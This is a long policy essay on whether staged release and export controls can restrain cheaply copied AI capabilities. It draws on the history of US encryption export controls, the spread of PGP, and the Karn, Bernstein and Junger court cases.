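# Can staged release restrain AI capabilities that are cheap to replicate? The evidence of cryptography export controls

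## Encryption, export licences and the staged release of AI models

Staged release means making an AI model available in steps, by size, user group or safeguards, instead of to everyone at once. The developer hopes to learn what the model can do, and to give others time to prepare, before it reaches anyone who would misuse it. Some developers also withhold a model, method or finding with no set release date. Both practices may achieve little if others can soon build the same thing.

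From the 1970s to 2000, the United States government required export licences to limit the spread of strong encryption, which scrambles data so that only the intended reader can recover it. It then gave up most of those controls. The episode is an obvious precedent for AI because anyone could copy encryption software, and foreign programmers could write their own.

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026), two of the leading American AI developers, announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies told the US government, restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods. In their joint statement, they argue that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act, and that slowing legitimate research will not prevent adversaries from making similar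 discoveries. Together, these claims justify secrecy only if the head start is long enough for defenders to use. The head start is the time between when a capability first exists and when it becomes available to people outside the controller's reach.

### Keys and key length

In secret-key encryption, the sender and the recipient hold the same key, a string of ones and zeros. The sender's program uses the key to scramble the message in a fixed set of steps, the algorithm, and the recipient's program uses it to reverse them. The algorithm can be public because security depends on keeping the key secret. The Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the US government issued in 1977, works this way. So does AES, the most widely used secret-key cipher today, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026).

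Two strangers who want to use a secret key must first share it without anyone intercepting it. Public-key encryption, which academic researchers published in the 1970s, removes this problem. Each user has a pair of mathematically related keys, publishes one and keeps the other private. Anyone can encrypt a message with the published key, but only the holder of the private key can decrypt it. This suits the internet, where, as the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* points out, users may not already know one another. Because public-key encryption is slow, most programs use it only to agree on a fresh secret key, then encrypt the message with that key.

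An attacker who knows the algorithm but not the secret key can try every key in turn, and each bit added to the key doubles the number to try. A 40-bit key has 2^40 possible values, about 1.1 trillion. A 56-bit key, the length used in DES, has 2^56, which is 65,536 times as many. The National Research Council's *Export Controls* (1996), a chapter in a study of US cryptography policy, reports that in January 1996 an undergraduate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found a 40-bit key in eight days, using one $83,000 graphics computer that could have tested all the possible keys in 15 days. At that rate, it would have needed about 2,700 years to test every 56-bit key and more than 10^25 years to test every 128-bit key.

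Longer keys require almost no extra computing from the user, so government and industry argued largely about key length. IBM's original design for DES had a 128-bit key, but the published standard had a 56-bit key, after IBM had held discussions with the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. The lengths of public and secret keys can't be compared directly, because an attacker can break a public key by solving a mathematical problem, such as splitting a huge number into its factors, instead of trying every key. A 512-bit public key is therefore weak, even though a 128-bit secret key is strong.

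### Encryption as a munition

After the Second World War, almost all buyers of cryptography were soldiers, diplomats and intelligence services, and in 1954 the United States put it on its Munitions List alongside weapons. In the 1990s the State Department controlled its export under the Arms Export Control Act, through the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). The regulations covered any equipment or software that could keep information secret. They also covered "technical data", meaning knowledge about cryptography outside any product, such as an algorithm described in ordinary prose. The same algorithm written in computer code counted as a product.

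Disclosing technical data to a foreign national inside the United States could also count as an export. Lawyers call this a deemed export, and the idea returned in June 2026, when the government put two Anthropic models under export control. In the 1990s the rule left professors unsure whether they could teach cryptography to foreign graduate students, although the National Research Council found that officials generally did not enforce it. Export law could still be used as a warning. *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996), from the National Research Council, describes an earlier case. In the late 1970s Stanford researchers, including Martin Hellman, planned a conference talk on work related to public-key cryptography, and an NSA employee unofficially told the engineers' professional body that the talk could break export law. The researchers consulted their university's lawyers and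 went ahead.

A company that wanted to sell encryption abroad applied to the State Department's Office of Defense Trade Controls. The NSA's role was formally advisory. It assessed how sensitive the product was and who would use it, and advised on whether the item belonged on the Munitions List. In practice, companies negotiated with the NSA before they applied, often over changes to the product. The NSA could accurately report decisions within a few weeks because it measured from the formal application, while companies included the much longer talks beforehand. Some companies never applied because they learned in those talks that they would be refused.

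Goods with both civilian and military uses fell under another law, the Export Administration Act, which the Commerce Department applied through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The table is based on the National Research Council's comparison of the two systems as they stood in 1996.

| | State Department (ITAR) | Commerce Department (EAR) |
|---|---|---|
| What puts an item on the list | Military character, in broad categories | Specific performance levels |
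| Approval before export | Generally needed | Generally not needed |
| Grounds for refusal | Very general, such as the national interest | Specific, such as likely diversion to a banned country |
| Time limit for a decision | None | 120 days |
| Foreign availability | Officials may ignore it | Officials must consider it |
| Appeal to a judge | No | Yes |

Foreign availability, the existence of an equivalent product outside the controlling country, matters most for the comparison with AI. The Commerce rules required officials to consider an exporter's argument that a control was pointless because foreigners already sold the same thing, while the munitions rules let officials disregard it. President Clinton moved export control of commercial encryption to the Commerce Department in late 1996, but the Congressional Research Service notes that the foreign-availability provisions still did not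 apply to encryption.

Even before that transfer, a company could get the easier treatment by weakening its product's encryption. Under a 1992 agreement, mass-market software qualified for the Commerce list if it used export-grade encryption, which meant 40-bit secret keys exchanged with public keys of no more than 512 bits. The National Research Council's committee found no analytical basis for the 40-bit figure and thought it was most likely a political compromise. Banks and the foreign subsidiaries of American firms could usually get licences for stronger encryption.

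After talking to senior officials, the committee said the export controls were meant to *delay* the spread of strong cryptography and let the government see what companies were developing. Intelligence officials expected their ability to read foreign traffic to decline in the long run. It would therefore be unfair to judge the policy a failure merely because strong encryption eventually spread.

### How developers release AI models

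A trained language model is a very large file of numbers, called weights or parameters. Training adjusts these numbers until the model predicts text well, and they hold much of what it has learned. Anyone with the file and sufficient hardware can run the model and alter it, including by removing its safeguards. American developers generally keep the weights of their most capable models on private servers and sell hosted access, which lets customers send requests and receive answers while the developer can monitor the traffic or cut a customer off. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. Krywko (2026), in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, cautions that open-weight does not mean open-source, since the developer may still keep the training data and methods private.

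Hosted access protects a model's weights, but a competitor can still train its own model on the answers, a technique called distillation. Distillation does not copy the original model, but it can make an imitation cheaper to build.

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) arranges the ways of releasing an AI system on a scale from closed to open. At the closed end, nobody outside the developer can use the system, and outsiders may not know that it exists. The developer can then give access to selected partners, open a hosted service to the public, or add a programming interface that lets customers build the model into their own software. A more open release makes the model's weights public, and a fully open one also includes the training data and code. In a staged release, the developer moves along this scale over time, or sometimes releases successively larger versions of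 the model. OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months in 2019, and studied possible harms during that period.

The stages can be very short. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service, intending to publish the weights later, but they leaked after 12 days. On 23 October 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot AI put its Kimi K3.1 Pro model on a hosted service and promised the full weights by 4 November (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). A developer can withdraw a hosted model from a customer, but once thousands of people have downloaded the weights, it cannot recall them.

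The encryption rules had similar stages. Anyone abroad could have 40-bit keys, banks and American subsidiaries could usually have longer ones, and buyers inside the United States faced no legal limit.

### Copying, rebuilding and running

"Cheap to replicate" can refer to the cost of copying an existing file, rebuilding the capability without the file, or running it. Encryption software was cheap to copy, rebuild and run. PGP, the free encryption program that Phil Zimmermann released in 1991, is the standard example. For a frontier AI model, one of the most capable of its day, the three costs differ much more.

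Encryption software and AI model weights are both cheap to copy. The National Research Council described software as reproducible without limit, at low cost and with perfect fidelity, so a single program taken abroad could be copied any number of times. PGP fitted on a floppy disk. Kimi K3, the July 2026 predecessor of K3.1 Pro, has 2.8 trillion parameters according to the chip maker NVIDIA (2026). At four bits each, they take up about 1.4 terabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard drive. The important difference is that PGP was on the internet from the start, while a withheld model's weights are on its developer's servers. Others can copy them at almost no cost only once somebody has leaked, stolen or published them.

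The analogy between encryption and AI models is weakest when it comes to rebuilding them from scratch. The mathematics behind PGP was already in print, and a capable programmer with a home computer could write an encryption program from it. Writing a good one was harder. When the National Research Council's committee read the manuals of foreign encryption products, it found elementary mistakes, such as a British program that accepted keys one character long. But the obstacle was skill, which is hard to control with export licences. A large AI model requires both skill and a great deal of computing hardware. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) gives a budget of about 70 days on 512 NVIDIA B200 chips for the main phase of training, equivalent to about 98 years on a single chip. This leaves out staff, data and failed experiments. A.X K2 is also not a frontier model. It uses 33 billion parameters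 at a time, compared with 104 billion for Kimi K3.

Even so, other developers do pay to rebuild a capability, and quickly. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put the best open-weight model 93 days behind the closed frontier on 3 December 2026. Once one developer has rebuilt a capability and posted the weights, everyone else need only pay to copy them. The number of organisations that could afford to train such a model is therefore a poor guide to how many will end up with one.

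PGP ran on a personal computer, but Kimi K3 needs data-centre equipment. NVIDIA tested it on eight of its GB300 chips, and a user's deployment report, *Kimi-K3 on 16× H200 141GB*, describes spreading it over two machines with eight older chips each. Krywko reported that Moonshot itself stopped taking new subscriptions three days after unveiling K3, because demand had outgrown its computing capacity. People who only want to use such a model face a much lower barrier, since other companies can buy the chips and rent out access. Moonshot charged $2 per million tokens (word fragments) of input for K3.1 Pro, and $10 per million of output. The cost of running a model will therefore not keep many people from using it, but unlike PGP's users, whoever serves it on a large scale owns equipment that a government can find.

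These differences allow serious disagreement about what the encryption record implies for AI. One view is that controls on software fail once people can copy it or write their own, and mostly burden those who obey them. Another is that delaying a capability is worthwhile even if it eventually spreads, because defenders can use the time. A third is that governments and developers should choose a different control point (the thing or actor a restriction applies to) and regulate chips, hosted services and suppliers instead of trying to stop files and ideas from spreading.

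## PGP and the retreat from US export controls, 1991 to 2000

The evidence for all three views comes from the same decade. It runs from June 1991, when Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Boulder, Colorado, released PGP, to January 2000, when the Commerce Department let Americans post the source code of encryption programs online as long as they notified the government. Source code is the text a programmer writes, which a program called a compiler turns into working software. Much of the legal fight was about whether source code is speech or a machine.

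### How PGP came out and spread

PGP, short for Pretty Good Privacy, encrypts email with public keys. Zimmermann had been working towards it since the mid-1980s. Garfinkel's *My Secret Life with Phil Zimmermann* describes how another programmer, Charlie Merritt, visited Boulder in November 1986 and taught Zimmermann the fast arithmetic that the public-key method RSA requires. Zimmermann still hadn't finished PGP nearly five years later.

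The prospect of a legal restriction led Philip Zimmermann to release PGP sooner. Senate Bill 266 called on makers of communications equipment to ensure that the government could "obtain the plain text contents" of messages when the law authorised it, according to the text kept online by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil liberties group. This "sense of Congress" resolution had no legal force, and it failed soon afterwards. In a 1996 court statement, *Declaration of Philip R. Zimmermann*, he explained that he had wanted Americans to have cryptography "before it became illegal to use it", and had made PGP free so that it would spread widely. He missed five mortgage payments while finishing it.

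Zimmermann (2001) describes PGP's release in *PGP Marks 10th Anniversary*. On 5 June 1991 he sent the program to a friend, Allan Hoeltje, who posted it on PeaceNet, an internet provider that political activists used in many countries. He also sent it to Kelly Goen, who posted it to Usenet, a worldwide system of discussion groups in which computers passed messages to one another. Zimmermann asked Goen to mark the Usenet posting "US only" because he thought the tag controlled where the message went. The tag was only advisory, and computers abroad copied the posting like any other.

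The version of PGP that left the country was flawed, partly because it relied on Bass-O-Matic, a cipher of Zimmermann's own that Garfinkel describes as insecure. But Zimmermann had included the source code, so other programmers could replace the weak parts. Volunteers in several countries did so, and in September 1992 they and Zimmermann released PGP 2.0, which had a stronger cipher and was available in about ten languages. In November 1994, Zimmermann (1995) wrote in *Author's preface to the book* that very little of his original code remained. Stopping the first version at the border would have denied programmers abroad the starting point for a much better program.

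The NSA may have seen it the same way. In *PGP Marks 30th Anniversary*, Zimmermann (2021) describes a 2004 conversation with Robert Morris Sr., who had retired from the agency. Morris told him the NSA had worried particularly that the source code would teach many people to write strong public-key software. The account relies on Zimmermann's recollection of what Morris remembered, and no agency document has confirmed it.

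Patent law also failed to stop the program from spreading. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had patented RSA in the United States, and lawyers for its licensee, RSA Data Security, wrote to universities and online services demanding that they remove PGP. Zimmermann promised the company to stop distributing copies. In March 1993, Garfinkel went to Zimmermann's hotel room at a conference, where a third man handed Garfinkel a disk containing PGP.

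### The investigation

US Customs Service agents first visited Zimmermann in February 1993, according to Reason's *Code Blues*. That September, a federal grand jury in San Jose, California, subpoenaed two software publishers. ViaCrypt, in Phoenix, was planning to sell a licensed version of PGP, and Austin Code Works, in Texas, sold a version that other developers could build into their own programs. *Federal Inquiry on Software Examines Privacy Programs* (Markoff, 1993) reported that the grand jury demanded all their records on the international distribution of PGP. Both companies said they had no plans to sell abroad.

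Exporting munitions without a licence carried up to ten years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. In letters to journalists in 1995 (*Dubois' correspondence*), Zimmermann's lawyer, Philip Dubois, wrote that prosecutors would have to prove that Zimmermann had exported PGP or conspired to, and that no court had yet decided whether posting a file on the internet was an export. Zimmermann had not personally uploaded PGP. Despite these difficulties, the investigation continued, and in November 1994 Customs officers detained and questioned him at Dulles airport, outside Washington, when he returned from a speaking tour in Europe.

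On 11 January 1996 the government closed its investigation and decided not to prosecute Zimmermann over the June 1991 Usenet posting. *News Release* (Dubois, 1996) reproduces the prosecutor's letter. In a press statement, the US Attorney extended the decision to everyone involved but declined to give reasons. Dubois, Zimmermann's defence lawyer, speculated that his client might have broken no law, or that the government might have feared a ruling that an internet posting was not an export or that the export law was unconstitutional. The prosecutor, William Keane, told the Wall Street Journal, "I caution people against concluding the Internet is now free for export" (quoted in McCullagh, 1996, *Re: Zimmermann case is dropped*).

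In 1995 Zimmermann's lawyer, Dubois, insisted that Zimmermann had meant PGP for US citizens and had taken steps to keep it in the country. In 2021 Zimmermann wrote that he had wanted it to spread worldwide, but could not say so during the investigation because it would have helped the prosecutor prove intent. The later account is more believable because he no longer had a reason to distort it. The "US only" tag reflects what he asked Goen to do, but doesn't establish whether he hoped PGP would stay in the country.

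Zimmermann has also argued, since at least 1994, that the investigation made PGP more popular by giving it a "forbidden" flavour. That is plausible, since the case attracted wide press coverage, but he offers no figures, and PGP had already spread worldwide before Customs began investigating.

### The same code in a book and on a disk

While prosecutors were considering Zimmermann's case, Phil Karn, a Qualcomm engineer acting on his own behalf, tested the export rules. In February 1994 he asked the State Department whether he needed a licence to export *Applied Cryptography*, a 1994 textbook by Bruce Schneier that printed the source code of several strong ciphers. Within three weeks the department replied that the book fell outside its jurisdiction. A week later Karn asked about a floppy disk containing the same code, and officials told him that the disk was a munition.

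Karn appealed twice within the State Department. Its final refusal relied on the distinction between technical data and products (U.S. State Department, 1995). The department argued that the disk needed a licence because the software on it "can function to encrypt communications". The files on the disk were only text, like the pages of the book, but the department reasoned that a user could compile them "with little effort". A foreign reader of the book would have to type the code in first.

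Karn sued in September 1995 and lost the following March. In *Karn v. US Dept. of State*, Richey (1996) dismissed his argument that the distinction was arbitrary, citing the Arms Export Control Act, which barred judges from reviewing what the government put on the Munitions List. On the constitutional claims, Richey assumed, without deciding, that source code counted as speech. He accepted that the government was restricting the code because officials worried about foreigners using it, not because they objected to any idea it expressed. American courts judge restrictions of that kind leniently. The government has to show that it has the power to act, that the rule serves an important interest, and that it limits speech no more than necessary.

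Karn argued that the restriction served no interest because the same ciphers were already available abroad. Richey declined to consider this because the President had decided that the spread of cryptographic products would harm the country, and a court would not second-guess a foreign-policy judgement. Richey added that Karn could not genuinely dispute that, without the restriction, foreign intelligence targets would have more cryptographic products to choose from. On this reasoning, a control need only make a capability somewhat less available, even if it keeps it from no one, and Karn had conceded that encrypting with the printed code took more time and effort than using the disk.

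Karn appealed, but the government moved control of non-military encryption exports to the Commerce Department before the appeals court could rule. In January 1997 the D.C. Circuit's *Decision in Karn Case* (1997) sent the dispute back to the lower court to reconsider under the new rules. Commerce also refused Karn. In February 1999 a new judge agreed to hear evidence, which Karn called good news in his case history (1999), but the rules changed again before the court reached a judgment.

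### Exporting PGP on paper

Zimmermann inferred from the ruling on Schneier's book that he could export PGP by printing its source code. MIT Press set the entire source code in a typeface that a scanner could read, and in January 1995 it asked the State Department to confirm that the book could be exported. When the department did not answer, MIT Press wrote again, giving it ten days, and published in March. Zimmermann heard informally that the State Department, the NSA and the Commerce Department could not agree.

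Booksellers sold the book abroad without waiting for the answer. Hortmann (1995), a mathematician at the University of Bremen, noted in *new source of PGP sourcecode* that the foreword warned the book might not be exportable, but that international distributors seemed to take no notice. By September he was reconstructing the program from its pages.

The larger test came in 1997, after Zimmermann had founded a company, PGP Inc. By then, Commerce's rules did not control printed books of encryption source code, although the department reserved the option to restrict print that a machine could scan. The company published PGP 5.0 in mid-June as 12 volumes containing 6,000 pages of code, according to The Irish Times' *Publish and be scanned*. Ståle Schumacher, a Norwegian activist, organised the scanning in Europe. *Text Formatting in Literary Works* (Antonomasia, 1997) records that about 80 volunteers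 proofread the result. The group posted the code on a University of Oslo website in August. IEEE Cipher's *PGP 5.0 Source Code Exported -- Legally?* expressed uncertainty about whether any US court had approved this kind of export.

The previous lawful copy took about two months. For version 5.5, Schumacher and Teun Nijssen of Tilburg University did all the work themselves in roughly 100 hours between Christmas 1997 and 5 January. Camphausen (1998) circulated Nijssen's explanation in *Surprisingly fast PGP5.5(i) scanning and proofreading*. Their scanner now had an automatic feeder and took just under 30 seconds a page. PGP Inc. had printed the new books with visible marks for tabs and repeated spaces, which scanning software tends to miscount, and supplied a program that repaired common errors. Correcting 100 pages took between half an hour and four hours.

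Those 100 hours are a fair measure of the extra effort that Richey thought could justify treating a disk differently from a book. But only the scanners had to make that effort. Once they had posted the code, everyone else could download it as easily as if it had been exported on a disk. People who didn't care about the law could get it even sooner, because somebody had put a copy of PGP 5.0 on a Dutch server before the scanners finished.

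Participants have since claimed more for the books than the dates allow. President Clinton ordered strong cryptography moved from the Munitions List to the Commerce Department in November 1996, about seven months before the books came out. In *The History of Code is Free Speech*, Hoffman (2020), who worked at PGP Inc., describes secretly handing a box of the books to a friend, who sent it abroad by courier. Commerce investigated briefly and concluded that selling a book was legal. Hoffman writes that the move to Commerce followed "within a few short months", but Commerce would have had no reason to investigate if the move had not already happened.

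### *Bernstein* and *Junger*

Daniel Bernstein challenged the rules more directly than Karn. As a mathematics student at the University of California, Berkeley, he had written an encryption system called Snuffle and wanted to publish a paper on it with the source code. The State Department told him he would need a licence. He sued in 1995 with EFF's support, arguing that the requirement was a prior restraint, a rule that forces people to get official permission before they speak. American courts rarely tolerate prior restraints, and those they allow must include quick decisions and prompt access to a judge, which the munitions rules did not provide.

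Judge Marilyn Hall Patel agreed with Bernstein at each stage. In April 1996 she held that source code is speech, and in December she held that the State Department's rules were unconstitutional. By then Clinton had signed the order moving encryption controls to the Commerce Department, so Bernstein challenged the replacement rules too. Patel struck those down in August 1997, finding that they singled out encryption software and were aimed at a whole field of scientific research and discussion. The government appealed and obtained a stay, so other exporters could not rely on her injunction.

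In May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld her decision two to one. The majority reasoned that cryptographers use source code to express ideas to each other, much as mathematicians use equations, and that the rules gave officials almost unlimited discretion over what cryptographers could publish. The dissenting judge thought source code was mainly a way to make a computer do something, and that exporting it was not speech just because it was occasionally used for teaching. The same disagreement could arise over AI model weights, though people seldom read weights to learn from them.

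On 30 September 1999 the Ninth Circuit agreed to rehear the case before 11 judges and withdrew the panel's opinion, so lawyers could no longer rely on it as precedent. The new export rules came out before the rehearing, and the court sent the case back to Patel. Bernstein objected to what remained of the rules, but in October 2002 the government told the court that it would not enforce several portions of them, according to a press release from Bernstein that McCullagh (2002) circulated in *DOJ says Bernstein encryption case is moot, should be dismissed*. A year later the judge dismissed the case and invited Bernstein to return if the government made a "concrete threat".

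Peter Junger, a law professor in Cleveland, wanted to post encryption programs on his website for a course on computers and the law. The Commerce Department told him that he could export a printed textbook chapter containing code, but would need a licence for the electronic version. In 1998 a district judge ruled against him on the grounds that source code is primarily functional. The Sixth Circuit reversed that decision in April 2000, holding that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It did not hold that the export rules were unconstitutional. It acknowledged that national security could outweigh the interest in speech, and returned the case to the district court to consider the new rules issued that January.

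Junger then settled. In comments reproduced by LinuxSecurity's *the bernstein cryptography case is dismissed*, he said he did not want to risk the Sixth Circuit victory, though he still thought the new rules constitutionally questionable. His case became the leading one on software as speech, but it binds courts in only four states and leaves open how far the government may restrict code because of what the code can do.

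Karn accepted dismissal too. In *The Applied Cryptography Case*, Karn (2000) wrote that for all practical purposes he had got everything he wanted. He also said that two appeals courts had held that the First Amendment protects source code, but one of those opinions had been withdrawn nine months earlier. No appeals court ruling that the encryption controls violated the Constitution remained in force, and the Supreme Court never heard any of the cases. The government had changed the rules twice, in 1996 and 2000, and each time a court sent a pending appeal back without deciding it.

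### The rules and the key searches

While the lawyers argued about source code, companies cared mostly about finished products, for which key length mattered more. Under the 1992 agreement between the NSA and the Software Publishers Association, a trade group, mass-market programs with 40-bit keys went through a 7- or 15-day review. Markoff reported in 1993 that the NSA was believed to break such codes easily. Over the next few years, people without an intelligence agency's budget showed that they could break them too.

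| Date | Change in the export rules | Public key search |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | Fast review for mass-market software with 40-bit keys | |
| August 1995 | | 40-bit key: 8 days on about 120 workstations and a few larger computers |
| November and December 1996 | Commerce takes over; 56-bit keys for companies that promise key recovery | |
| January 1997 | | 40-bit key: 3.5 hours on about 250 workstations |
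| June 1997 | | 56-bit key: about three months on tens of thousands of volunteers' computers |
| July 1998 | | 56-bit key: 56 hours on one machine costing less than $250,000 |
| September to December 1998 | 56-bit keys without key recovery | |
| September 1999 | White House announces the end of most key-length limits | |
| January 2000 | New rules take effect, with an exception for public source code | |

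Damien Doligez, a researcher in France, carried out the 1995 search against the export version of Netscape's web browser, using idle computers. Netscape valued the computing time at about $10,000 and pointed out that he had recovered the key to only one session, but anyone with access to a university's machines could recover another the same way. In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a Berkeley student, won $1,000 from RSA Data Security by finding a 40-bit key with an afternoon of computing.

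Clinton's Executive Order 13026, of 15 November 1996, moved control of commercial encryption exports to the Commerce Department but kept much of the old approach. Under the order, officials were to control encryption software for what it could do, regardless of any information it might also convey. The State Department had taken the same position against Karn. The new rules also treated posting such software on the internet as an export unless the person took precautions against foreign downloads, which settled for future cases the question that had troubled Zimmermann's prosecutors.

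Companies could export 56-bit products for two years if they promised to build in key recovery by the end of 1998. Key recovery was a form of key escrow, in which a third party holds copies of keys so that the government can decrypt messages. The government was offering longer keys in exchange for another way to read messages, as it had with the Clipper chip a few years earlier.

The 56-bit limit soon looked weak as well. In June 1997, volunteers found a DES key after months of work by thousands of computers. Robert Litt, a senior Justice Department official, cited that effort in March 1998 as evidence that the government could not simply break whatever it intercepted. Four months later, EFF unveiled a machine it had built for less than $250,000, including the design work. The machine tested about 90 billion keys a second, enough to try every DES key in about nine days, and found the correct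 key in 56 hours. A second machine would have cost much less because the design was finished. EFF published the plans and software as a book, partly because the export rules restricted their electronic publication.

The searches made it hard for anyone to tell a bank or a foreign customer that the exportable product was safe, though the NSA learned nothing new from them about key lengths. In September 1998, two months after EFF's demonstration, the White House said it would let companies export 56-bit products without key recovery, and Commerce issued the rule in December. The dates fit two explanations. Officials may have released each key length once they could read it cheaply or, more simply, they may have given up a limit once it had become embarrassing to defend.

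On 16 September 1999 the White House went much further, announcing that companies would be able to export encryption of any key length to most customers after a one-time technical review. The rules implementing this took effect on 14 January 2000. Sales of some products to foreign governments still needed a licence, and exports to a few embargoed countries remained illegal. Anyone could post publicly available source code without a review if they sent the Commerce Department a copy or its internet address.

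### Why the government gave way

The government has not published the internal discussions behind the 1999 decision. It said publicly that the new policy balanced privacy, commerce and security, and it paired the announcement with a request for $80 million to improve the FBI's ability to deal with encrypted evidence. The causes therefore have to be inferred from what officials conceded and when.

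The court cases explain the exception for source code better than they explain the rest of the policy. The exception freed almost exactly the material that the Ninth Circuit panel had protected in May 1999, and it removed the main grievance of all three plaintiffs before any of them could get a final judgment. But no court had ruled that a company could sell a compiled program with 128-bit keys abroad. Even on source code, the government did not have to act immediately, because Patel's injunction was suspended. The Sixth Circuit ruled in Junger's favour only after the new rules were in force.

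Finished products mattered most to the software industry, which had complained for years. Weitzner (1993), in *Notes from House Hearing on Cryptography Export Controls*, lists witnesses from the Business Software Alliance, the Software Publishers Association and Digital Equipment Corporation, along with Zimmermann. The NSA testified in a secret session, so outsiders couldn't compare the sales that companies said they were losing with the intelligence the agency said it would lose. Lost sales alone can't explain the timing of the retreat, because the companies made much the same case in 1993 and the 40-bit limit lasted another three years.

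By 1999, more businesses needed encryption than in 1993, when demand came mainly from banks and software firms. Once people began shopping and banking over the internet, any company with a website had a reason to want it, and weak keys in browsers became a problem for American customers too. The order in which the government made exceptions supports growing business demand as an explanation for the looser controls. Banks and American subsidiaries came first, and in 1998 officials added insurers, health organisations and online merchants in several dozen countries. By the time the general rule changed, many of the largest legitimate buyers already had an exemption.

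Congress never passed a law ending the controls. In July 1996, McCullagh judged in *Zimmermann's open letter and Congressional crypto-musing* (1996) that the Pro-CODE bill, which would have relaxed them, would not pass that year because there was no time left and supporters of the security agencies in the Senate would block it. By 1999 more than half the members of the House had co-sponsored a similar bill, the Security and Freedom through Encryption Act. The White House made its announcement before the House could vote. The bill might still have failed in the Senate or been vetoed, but by acting first the administration could keep the reviews, the embargoes and its power to change the rules later, all of which a statute might have taken away.

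Foreign products strengthened every other argument against the controls. American companies could name competitors who sold what they could not, and PGP was on servers all over Europe. But officials had known about foreign products for several years before 1999 and had decided that the controls were worth keeping anyway. Markoff wrote in 1993 that PGP's international spread already suggested such restrictions might be impossible to enforce, and Clinton's 1996 order kept the controls even where equivalent foreign products existed.

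For that policy to work, allied governments also had to restrict their own companies, and their support was uneven. In December 1998 the United States persuaded the other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate export controls, to restrict mass-market encryption above 64 bits, but each country applied the agreement in its own way. In January 1999 France, which had long restricted encryption even at home, announced that it would allow 128-bit keys. In June Germany said it would not limit their use and wanted its encryption industry to grow. An American company that obeyed the rules could now expect to lose business to firms in allied countries, and the United States would gain little intelligence from the restrictions.

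Of these causes, internet commerce and the pressure it created in Congress probably did the most to end the limits on commercial products. Both were growing quickly in the late 1990s, and they account for the concessions that mattered most to exporters. The lawsuits probably determined how the government treated source code. The key searches ended the compromise in which companies could sell products with shorter keys abroad and call them adequate.

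PGP's part in the retreat is harder to measure. Zimmermann credits it with starting the struggle that led Western democracies to drop their restrictions, and it did give opponents of the controls a sympathetic person to defend and a working example. But the US government kept its restrictions for more than eight years after PGP reached foreign users. It could do so because the controls could still delay the spread of strong encryption built into the software most people already had, even after they had failed to stop a free program that a determined person could find and learn to use.

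Some campaigners against the rules doubt that they won. Muffett's *The PGPi scanning project* quotes Ian Grigg calling the 1999 decision "a tactical withdrawal from ground that wasn't sustainable". The new rules give his view some support. The Commerce Department still reviewed commercial products before export, and the government decided which parts of the old system to give up.

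## The view that controls on copyable software fail

Critics had called the encryption controls futile for years before the government relaxed them. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, published a blunt version of this argument on 17 September 1999, the day after the White House announced the end of most key-length limits. In *Strong Cryptography*, Reinhold (1999) called it "a simple matter of fact that export controls are futile" because the public and criminals could already get strong encryption, and he included a page of web links as proof.

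Security researchers revived the argument in June 2026, after the US government put two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, under export control. Katie Moussouris runs Luta Security, which helps organisations handle reports of flaws in their software. She wrote in the company's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that restricting the models would harm defenders "while doing nothing to impede attackers". She also signed an open letter asking the Commerce Secretary to lift the controls. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former chief security officer, led the group behind the letter, according to SC Media's *100 plus cyber leaders experts urge feds not to block fable access*.

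Critics argue that controls on copyable software do more harm than they prevent. They reason that the knowledge needed to build the software is public and that rebuilding it from that knowledge takes little effort. They also argue that the people a government most wants to stop are the most willing to rebuild or copy the software, so people who obey the rules bear most of the burden.

### Public knowledge and cheap rebuilding

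The first premise is hard to dispute for encryption, since DES and the main public-key methods had already been published. In another Cato paper, *The Myth of Superiority of American Encryption Products*, Wolfe (1998) argued that the United States had no monopoly on the mathematics and that foreign products were at least as good as American ones.

Stephen Walker had seen how easily a company could rebuild a program abroad. He had spent 22 years in the Defense Department, some of them at the NSA, before founding Trusted Information Systems (TIS), a computer security company. Walker (1993) told a House subcommittee, on behalf of the Software Publishers Association, that TIS had written an email encryption program from a published international specification. The British Ministry of Defence was interested, but TIS could not export the program because it used DES and RSA. The company got permission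 to export a 40-bit version but found no customers for it. Its new British office then hired British scientists to write the program again from the same specification, using versions of DES and RSA already available in Britain. TIS could apparently import the British program into the United States, even though it could not export the American one to Britain.

In May 1993 Walker's association had also commissioned a team to count foreign encryption products. The team searched product literature, trade journals and reference guides, and asked for information on the internet. Two people checked each entry, and the team telephoned manufacturers when the technical details were unclear. By October they had listed 264 foreign products from 21 countries that encrypted text, files or data, and 123 of these used DES. Britain accounted for 86. TIS kept up the survey until December 1997, when the list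 had grown to 656 products from 29 countries.

In *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (1999), Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues updated the list at George Washington University. They searched the web, consulted buyers' guides and posted appeals to newsgroups and mailing lists. In three weeks they found 149 more products, which brought the total to 805 from 35 countries. At least 167 of the 805, only about a fifth, used one or more of five algorithms that allowed longer keys than DES. Many still relied on DES, whose keys EFF had shown to be too short in 1998.

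The researchers were not neutral. Americans for Computer Privacy, a coalition that campaigned against the controls, paid for part of the survey, and two of the five researchers worked for Network Associates, which sold PGP. Their list is still useful evidence because it names each product and its maker, so officials could check it. The growth between surveys is less reliable evidence because the total depended partly on how hard people looked. Mexico's count, for example, rose from one to six because the team found one company with five products. For the same reason, the true number of foreign products was probably higher than 805.

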